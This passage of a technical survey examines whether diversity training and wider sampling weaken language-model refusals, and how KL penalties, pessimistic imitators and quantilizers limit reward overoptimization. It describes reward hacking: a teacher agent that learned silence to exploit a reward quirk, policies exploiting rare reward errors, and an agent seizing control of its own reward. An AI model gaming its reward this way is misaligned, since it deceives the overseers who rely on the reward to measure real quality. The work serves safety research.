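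Combining such a judge with a gate isn't straightforward because a win rate within a group is relative, so the best of eight incoherent stories can still win every comparison. A gate needs a fixed standard, which MoDA takes from the starting model's scores. With a comparison judge, the standard could be stories from the frozen starting model, and only new stories that beat them often enough would receive the diversity reward.

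## Whether more varied output is less safe

The quality scores in the last section mostly measured whether answers were useful, well written or correct, so they provide little direct evidence of whether a model still refuses harmful requests. A developer can get more varied answers by sampling more widely from a fixed model or by training the model to vary its answers more, and either could affect refusals. Several studies have measured how wider sampling affects refusals, but there is very little evidence on diversity training.

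### Sampling temperature

A developer running a language model chooses how to draw tokens from its probabilities. The sampling temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one makes them more even. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

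Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model starts its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time and a harmful answer 2% of the time. The probability of the harmful opening is 0.15% at a temperature of 0.6, 3.8% at 1.2 and 12.5% at 2. Two other common settings discard unlikely tokens instead. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

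In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied temperature, k and p on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They drew five responses to each harmful request and counted the request as safe only if all five were safe. For a 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 series, this score fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing k or p had little effect. Even at the model's recommended temperature of 0.6, only 35% of its responses to one set of requests were safe, so harmful continuations were probably among its more likely options. That would explain why discarding unlikely tokens didn't help.

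The all-five score can fall even if harmful answers become no more common. If a model always responds safely to half of all requests and never to the rest, its score is 50%. If it responds safely to every request half the time, at random, its score is 3%, although half of its answers are still safe. So we can't tell from the drop how much more often a single answer was harmful.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that raising the temperature made refusals less consistent but did not make full compliance more common. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and drew five responses at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the share of requests with mixed labels rose from 5% to 24% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5% to 13% for Gemma 3 12B. Full answers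 were least common at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature responses may have been too incoherent to count as answers. Responses were by far the least consistent for requests for copyrighted text and the most consistent for requests about self-harm.

In the largest of these studies, *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they drew ten samples at each of three temperatures. At T = 2, an average of 91.9% of the samples were still coherent refusals, but 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal. At T = 1 the range was 3.2% to 17.2%. Some of these prompts were harmless, so not every lost refusal did harm.

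Because these figures start from refused prompts, they also can only show refusals lost, though sampling sometimes adds refusals too. Across all the prompts that called for a refusal in the largest of the three datasets, models refused 1.2 to 9.6 percentage points less often at T = 2 than under greedy decoding. Part of the largest drop may be due to gibberish, which counted as a failure to refuse and made up as much as 7.2% of that model's output on the dataset. When a model had given a harmless answer under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of its samples at T = 2 were harmful.

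A temperature of 2 is also far from normal use. With its default settings, Llama 3.1 8B wrote degenerate text 99.97% of the time at T = 2, so Howard and colleagues had to use a stricter rule for discarding unlikely tokens. The three studies show that higher temperatures weaken refusals but have a fairly small effect on the average answer at ordinary settings.

### Keeping the refusals at high temperature

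Howard and colleagues propose a safeguard that settles whether to refuse before any random sampling begins:

1. Write the reply greedily and compare it, token by token, with a list of the model's usual refusal openings.
2. If the text stops matching, discard it and sample a new reply at the chosen temperature.
3. If the text keeps matching, finish the greedy reply and return it.

The check usually takes only a few tokens because refusals are formulaic. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 7B refused 91 harmful prompts in one benchmark, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I".

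| At T = 2 | Ordinary sampling | Refusal-gated decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy refusals preserved, on average | 91.9% | 98.3% |
| Refused prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten samples | 14.5–38.2% | 1.5–11.9% |

The check added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for prompts that the model didn't refuse. A variant that reads the model's internal activations before the model writes anything reduced the increase to 0.5% or less.

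Of the prompts that a model answered under greedy decoding, the safeguard still sent at least 98.1% to high-temperature sampling. It left the sampling probabilities for those prompts unchanged, so their answers stayed as varied as before. Two methods that screen prompts for harmful content preserved about as many refusals, but they were much less selective. On one benchmark, they used greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time, for up to 77% of the prompts that a model would have answered.

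The loss of diversity occurs on refused prompts, each of which gets one fixed refusal however often the user asks. These include harmless prompts that the model refuses by mistake, some of which it would have answered under ordinary sampling. Across models and datasets, the share of harmless prompts answered was 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower than with ordinary sampling.

The safeguard can't protect against a harmful prompt that the model answers under greedy decoding, because it only preserves decisions the model already makes. It also misses refusals that begin in an unfamiliar way. With Qwen2.5, it failed to recognise 20% of greedy refusals, although about 80% of the samples drawn in those cases were still refusals.

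### One harmful answer in a hundred

Developers who want variety often draw many answers to a prompt, and this increases the chance of getting a harmful one even if the model and temperature stay the same. If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that N answers include at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.5%, the results are:

| Number of answers | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
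|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 500 | 91.8% |

A set of 100 answers still contains only 0.5 harmful answers on average. That average matters if a system shows one answer at random, but if it shows or acts on all of them, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one is harmful.

Separate samples for one prompt are independent when the model and settings are fixed, so the formula holds if p is the rate for that prompt. It can be far off if p is an average over many prompts. Suppose one prompt in 200 always produces a harmful answer and the rest never do. The average rate is again 0.5%, but 100 answers to a randomly chosen prompt have only a 0.5% chance of including a harmful one, not 39%. Answers are also not independent when a model writes them all in a single reply, because each one then depends on those before it.

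Risk varies greatly between prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety-test prompts through two models, first 5 times each and then 150 times. Gemma 3n E4B gave unsafe responses 0.63% of the time in both runs. If every prompt had carried that same risk, 61% of prompts would have produced at least one unsafe response in 150 attempts, but only 5.1% did. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the unsafe rate also barely changed (7.50% and 7.54%), while the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554. A short test can therefore estimate the average rate well and still miss about half of the prompts that can produce unsafe responses.

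The judge's errors accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly and independently flags 0.5% of safe answers would flag at least one answer in 39% of sets of 100 safe answers. Broadwater and Broadwater's automated judge agreed with a human rater on 80% of 200 responses, so some of the rare failures are probably the judge's mistakes.

### Safety tests of diversity-trained models

None of these results shows what happens when training itself rewards diversity. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even at every token choice, including the choice between refusing and complying. Training can make a model's stories more varied without changing its refusals, or it can weaken the refusals at every temperature.

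The two approaches already differ in their effect on quality. Li and colleagues found that DARLING beat ordinary GRPO in both quality and variety at sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Even two sampling methods can produce similar variety with different side effects. In *XTC*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) describe a sampler that sometimes skips the most obvious of several plausible tokens. It lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score by at most 1.7 points, while a temperature that produced similar variety lowered it by 8.8.

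Direct tests of safety are hard to find. DARLING's main benchmarks cover general instructions, creative writing, novelty and mathematics, and the DivPO and DQO results described earlier cover invented personas, stories, general instructions and word problems. None of MoDA's 11 evaluation tasks covers harmful requests either. *Forty Shades of Blue* does acknowledge that MoDA might produce more varied but unsafe or misleading output, and suggests adding safeguards for fields such as medicine and law. It also argues that users can avoid the problem by leaving out the role prompts, but they then lose the extra variety.

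The closest thing to a safety result is MoDA's scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 57.9% for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, but fell from 44.8% to 34.5% for GLM-4-9B. Like MoDA's other accuracy scores, these scores don't cover the varied answers. A truthful model can also still help with a harmful request.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that responses to harmful requests share much more wording with one another than responses to ordinary requests do, and describes refusal as a special case in which many different prompts lead to nearly the same output. A diversity reward penalises this pattern, so refusals are worth testing specifically.

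DARLING's formula could reward a harmful answer more than a refusal. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a harmful request, and seven are refusals that mean the same thing while one complies. Each refusal differs from one of the seven other answers, so its diversity is 0.14, while the harmful answer's is 1. If the judge gives each refusal a quality of 7 and the harmful answer a quality of 2, multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of 1 and 2, and training favours the harmful answer. This is only a prediction from the formula, and a reward model that penalises harmful answers heavily enough would reverse it. A quality gate would also prevent the problem if the harmful answer scored below the threshold, and developers could switch off the diversity reward for requests that a model should refuse.

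*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives a more general reason for direct testing. It found that refusal behaviour was similar within model families, across sizes and generations, which suggests that it depends mainly on training after pretraining, when diversity rewards are also applied. It also found that how often a model refuses harmless requests is almost no help in predicting how often it complies with harmful ones. A useful experiment would therefore train the same model with and without the diversity reward, then measure both kinds of error over many samples at the same temperature. For MoDA, the experiment would also need to include the role prompts.

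### How variety could make models safer

Variety helps in testing because developers can't fix failures they never see. Broadwater and Broadwater found such failures by sampling repeatedly, and they also showed how to choose which prompts to retest first when testing is limited. Among prompts with no unsafe response in five attempts, they used wording and meaning to predict which were most likely to fail later. For Qwen, retesting the tenth ranked most likely to fail found 25% of the hidden failures, compared with an expected 10% for a random tenth. Test prompts can vary too. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) measures both the variety of the attacks generated during its safety training and how well the model refuses harmful requests.

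Variety may also help a model learn to be safe. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about whether a request is harmful. In the first stage of fine-tuning, they used a low learning rate and few passes through the data to keep the model's answers varied. After reinforcement learning, this lightly tuned model struck a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In early runs that used only harmful prompts and a safety reward, the model had collapsed into short refusals, even of harmless requests. Adding harmless and ambiguous prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, countered this. The method preserves variety but doesn't reward it, and lighter tuning changes more than variety, so the result supports diversity training only indirectly.

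Refusals can vary in wording without becoming less firm. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on 15 different refusal phrases answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful than models trained on one stock phrase did. Training on only the explanation, with no refusal phrase, worked even better. But more varied refusals would be harder for refusal-gated decoding to recognise by their opening words, so a model trained to give them might need the variant that reads internal activations.

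## Limiting distance from the original model

Quality gates and safety tests catch only the faults that a person or program can recognise. Developers can also limit how far a model moves from a version they already trust, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. This method doesn't require judging individual outputs. It assumes that the original model rarely does anything terrible, so a model that stays close to it rarely will either. The limit also restricts good departures, in some cases more than bad ones.

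### How the penalty reshapes a model

As shown earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Training toward this policy multiplies the probability ratio between two outputs by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. An output with zero probability under the original model stays impossible whatever its reward, but a language model gives almost every string at least a tiny probability.

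*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example of what this does under a flawed reward. A model has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score, and the rare third output has the highest reward although it is the worst. Suppose the spurious scores are 0, 0 and 1, which makes the rewards 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The best policies are then:

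| β | KL from original (nats) | Share of the worst output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 86% | 0.47 |

With a strong penalty, training mostly shifts probability from the second output to the first, so quality improves. As the penalty weakens, the third output's slightly higher reward outweighs its rarity. The best β depends on how wrong the reward is about rare outputs, which developers usually don't know.

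### What a budget allows

Instead of choosing β, developers can set a KL budget, a maximum distance in nats. Suppose the original model produces a certain output with probability p. Raising that to a, while scaling everything else down in proportion, costs

a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − p))

For an output that the original model produces once in 10,000 attempts, this gives:

| Budget (nats) | Highest probability the output can reach |
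|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 100% |

If a model is trained to always produce an output that had probability p under the original model, its KL divergence from the original is log(1/p). For an output with an original probability of 1 in 10,000, that is about 9.2 nats, so a limit of 10 nats would allow it. The same limit would allow the model to always produce any other single output with an original probability of at least 1 in 22,026.

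A limit on distance from the original model looks smaller when developers express it per token. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to ten nats over a 1,000-token answer, and the model doesn't have to distribute them evenly. It can use most of the ten nats on an unusual opening and then continue with text that the original model would be likely to produce after that opening.

Some other measures of distance penalize raising the probability of rare outputs more heavily than KL divergence does. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) mentions a proposal to use the chi-squared divergence, Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1, which grows with the probability ratio itself, whereas KL divergence grows with the ratio's logarithm. Raising the 1-in-10,000 output to 16% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 256, and making it certain gives 9,999.

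### True quality rises, then falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy and measured the true reward with the gold model.

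True reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy, the curves for true reward were:

- **Best-of-n sampling**, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score: d(a − b·d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(a − b·log d)

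The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so all the improvement is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it is gone at 7.4 times. The researchers chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that its prediction held. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the test extended the range from about 6 nats to about 10.

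With larger proxy reward models, or more data to train them, true reward peaked higher and declined more slowly. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n did for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or true reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot.

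At a given distance from the original model, true reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty's effect resembled that of stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later work has found the same basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula predicted GPT-4-judged win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Win rates still declined after correcting for answer length. Wang and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that overoptimization can begin before a model has gone through its training data once.

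### More data allows only a little more distance

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified setting in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The improvement over the original model is at most

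σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a budget of roughly log(pM), extra distance gives the model more room to exploit errors without raising the limit on real improvement.

The budget grows logarithmically with the amount of data. If pM is 1,000, the data can support a budget of about 7.6 nats. A thousand times as much data raises the budget to only 14.5 nats and the maximum improvement from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

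To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest true reward. It fitted far better than a straight line or √M, but for the smallest proxy it was statistically indistinguishable from log M. The experiments only reweighted or selected from 8,192 existing answers per prompt, so they don't show what happens when training changes the policy itself.

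The theory assumes that developers choose which answers to compare before learning anything about their quality. If they collect new comparisons as the model changes, they can ask people about the unusual answers it has started to produce. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model k times along the way would add b·d·log k to the final true reward if each round behaved like the first, though they didn't test this. Such updates would be especially important for a model trained with a departure reward.

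### Errors with heavy tails

The shape of the reward errors' distribution matters as well as their size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward U as the sum of true usefulness V and an error X. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and a light tail if that probability falls at least exponentially fast.

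Suppose the error under the original model exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in a heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in a light-tailed case. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t, which adds at least 10 to the average reward. The table lists the new policy's KL divergence from the original model.

| t | Share of outputs with an error above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
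| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

If the reward has a heavy tail, the policy can get the same extra reward with less and less KL by making its errors rarer and more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If usefulness has a light tail, the average usefulness of these policies approaches a value no higher than the original model's. In the table's last row, 99.9% of outputs come from the original model's ordinary range and the other 0.1% supply all the extra reward.

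The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and distance will more likely both keep growing, which might still bring real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds KL to a fixed target. A model that already gets most of its reward from rare, extreme errors can then give up quality and use the KL this frees to exploit those errors further.

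If usefulness and error are independent and both have light tails, and usefulness has no upper limit, the usefulness of the best policy grows without bound as β shrinks toward zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and an unbiased reward isn't enough to guarantee this result. In one of the researchers' examples, the reward is exact for unusually good or bad answers but noisy for ordinary ones. The highest-scoring answers are then mostly ordinary ones whose scores were raised by error.

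Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, except for an ambiguous result when the larger model scored random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average reward by only about 0.03. This evidence is indirect, because they couldn't search every sequence and measured total reward instead of error, and both reward models are fairly small.

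Gao and colleagues' models got worse, which shouldn't happen if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of an output's true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, because outputs that exploit them also tend to have features people dislike. Another possible explanation is that the older reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

A reward with a fixed maximum rules out the catastrophic case. Rewards from a program that scores answers 0 or 1 have a fixed maximum, as do diversity bonuses based on cosine similarity, but a raw prediction error may not. However, capping a reward can distort the task. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose capped reward would not reflect the size of very large gains and losses.

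### Why an uncertain imitator is a weak anchor

These results take the original model as a safe reference, an assumption that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. The people whose text or actions a model imitates may be trustworthy, but the model only approximates them, and the KL penalty measures distance from that approximation.

Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance because it has seen too little data to rule the action out. The KL divergence from person to imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training loss. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the person. If the agent is allowed a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator, it can take the action every time.

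More data reduces the problem in familiar situations, but a careful predictor should stay uncertain in new ones. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the person's behaviour. Each model gets a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits, so simpler models count for more. The argument has four steps:

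1. Pick an event that has never happened and is simple to describe.
2. For every model that fits the data, construct a twin that behaves identically until the event and afterwards follows a policy with near-maximal reward. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ.
3. The event hasn't happened yet, so the data can't tell a model from its twin. The twin keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
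4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives at least about that much probability to the switch. An agent that makes the switch pays roughly Δ bits of KL once, however long it then continues.

If Δ were 20 bits, the switch would add about 14 nats of divergence. Δ depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward, the event and one further number used in the search for the policy. It doesn't depend on whether the person would ever behave that way. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. The theorem matters for safety if near-maximal reward is a bad sign, for instance because the surest way for an agent to get it is to take control of its own reward.

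No real system is such an imitator, and the theorem doesn't give a value for Δ in practice. It also doesn't establish whether an agent could find the policy. Researchers can, however, test a more modest claim on current models, that a simple, unhumanlike habit adds little KL divergence once an agent has switched to it.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested that claim with a conversation between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines. An agent trained with reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines. Its reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how positive each student reply sounded. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference model for the KL limit.

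The researchers first tried the usual per-token penalty for distance from the original model. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty heavy enough to do so kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a policy whose total distance over a conversation couldn't exceed a set limit of 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which scored 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used much of its budget on the first few turns, because Mixtral predicted silence after several silent turns. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its budget moving toward the same pattern and only partly succeeded.

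GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts from the different teachers:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The teacher became more monotonous when it was allowed to depart further from the original model. When conversations were longer but the total KL budget was the same, the KL per token was lower, yet the share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total KL.

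They also estimate that fewer than 1 in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from would feature a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If so, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from the real data but within 10 nats of the model. The estimate is a guess, since nobody has counted such conversations. The experiment was also small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. Silence earned a high reward because of a quirk in the reward function, so the result supports the claim that simple habits add little distance from the model, but not the claim that near-maximal reward tends to involve such habits.

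### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a different reference model, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced. This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask the person what to do. Suppose three models of a driver are equally plausible:

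| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ordinary imitator (average) | Pessimistic imitator (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Swerve | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Accelerate | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0 | 0.3 |

With a KL limit of 2.3 nats from the ordinary imitator, an agent could accelerate every time. With any finite KL limit from the pessimistic imitator, it could never accelerate. If the set includes the true model of the driver, the pessimistic imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the driver does. A KL limit measured from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the driver. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

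This approach severely limits novelty, because an action is forbidden if even one plausible model rules it out. The agent also asks for help most often in new situations, where the models differ most. Mentor-guided exploration has a similar drawback. Cohen and colleagues accept that it could limit the potential of systems more capable than people, though they expect it to allow performance somewhat above human level.

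Requests for help become rarer over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but there can still be many of them. A probability that fell as 1/√t, for example, would meet this condition, yet there would be about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps and the total would never stop growing. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a realistic system. An ensemble of neural networks could stand in for the set of plausible models, but the guarantee would fail if every network missed the same possibility.

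### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, published in 2016, limits how much more likely any single action can become. A designer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by estimated reward. A q-quantilizer then picks at random from the top fraction q. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, described this in its announcement *New paper* (2015) as a compromise between imitating a person and maximising a reward.

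No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. It follows that, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

A 0.1-quantilizer can cause at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, even if nobody has identified the harm in advance. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected reward.

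This guarantee is much stricter than a KL limit of the same size. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from its base distribution. A policy constrained only by a 2.3-nat KL limit could raise the probability of a 1-in-10,000 action to about 32%, while the quantilizer could raise it only to 0.1%. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since it makes any answer at most n times as likely as in the base distribution, but at n = 60,000 this guarantees very little.

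The same limit applies to good strategies. If the base distribution produces a brilliant strategy with a probability of one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. The bound also weakens when a system makes many decisions in a row. If it quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, the factor of ten can multiply at each step, making a particular ten-step sequence up to ten billion times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Applying the method to complete plans or answers avoids this multiplication but requires a good base distribution over plans.

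In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) points out that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the reward's errors. The guarantee is useful when the measured reward may exceed true performance by any amount but can fall below it only by a limited amount. When the reward can fall below true performance without limit, pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee.

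Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In a pinball game, an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they beat reinforcement learning on true performance in all three tasks. On a hopping robot, imitating the top 1% of demonstrations also worked substantially better than imitating all of them, but on pinball and a hill-climbing car, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

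Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied. The top 1% of the 380 recorded games is only about four, so a shortage of examples may have cancelled the benefit of choosing better ones. The guarantee is also about the ideal quantilizer and doesn't cover a network's mistakes in imitating it.

### When a departure reward opposes the penalty

A departure reward can cancel a KL penalty. Suppose the objective adds c times −log π₀(y), a bonus for outputs that the original model finds unlikely. The best policy becomes

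π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 − c/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

When c equals β, the original model drops out of the formula, and when c is larger, the outputs that model produces least often have an advantage. In the earlier example, ten sensible outputs earn 1 and 100,000 nonsensical ones earn 0. The original model produces nonsense 0.1% of the time, spread evenly across the nonsensical outputs, and β is 0.2.

| Weight c of the rarity bonus | Share of nonsense under the best policy |
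|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.15 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 98.5% |

Most of the protection is gone before the weight on the bonus reaches β. A developer who tunes β without the bonus and adds the bonus later could therefore lose that protection without changing β.

Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus leaves distance from the original model uncontrolled. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the two on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Training with the KL penalty stayed stable, even at a higher learning rate. With the entropy bonus, KL grew roughly linearly in the smallest and largest models without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model became severely overoptimized at similar KL values. So a KL value that is harmless for one model can accompany failure in another. The entropy targets described earlier keep entropy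 near its starting value, but they do not limit distance either, because two policies with the same entropy can be far apart.

The limit on distance can also cancel the reward for departure. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examined earlier methods that train the reward model both to fit people's preferences and to maximise the best achievable objective, reward minus KL penalty. The second goal, the exploratory bonus, is meant to encourage high scores for unexplored answers, but the reward model can meet it by adding the same constant to every answer's score, which changes neither its predicted preferences nor the resulting policy. Li and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, the bonus leaves the set of policies unchanged. With several other measures of distance, it favours answers that the original model already gives often.

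Their alternative makes the bonus depend explicitly on the original model's probabilities, so that it encourages rarely sampled answers more strongly. Li and colleagues report that it shifted sampling toward such answers and generally gave better results than training without a bonus. But as the table above shows, a bonus that actually favours rare answers also weakens the protection that the penalty provides.

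Even without a direct conflict, a KL limit can restrict most heavily the kind of variety developers want. Suppose the original model gives one good answer 85% of the time and fifteen other good answers 1% of the time each. A model that used all sixteen equally often would have a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats from the original. A limit of one nat would rule that out, but it would allow an exploit that the original model produces once in 10,000 answers to appear in about 16% of answers.
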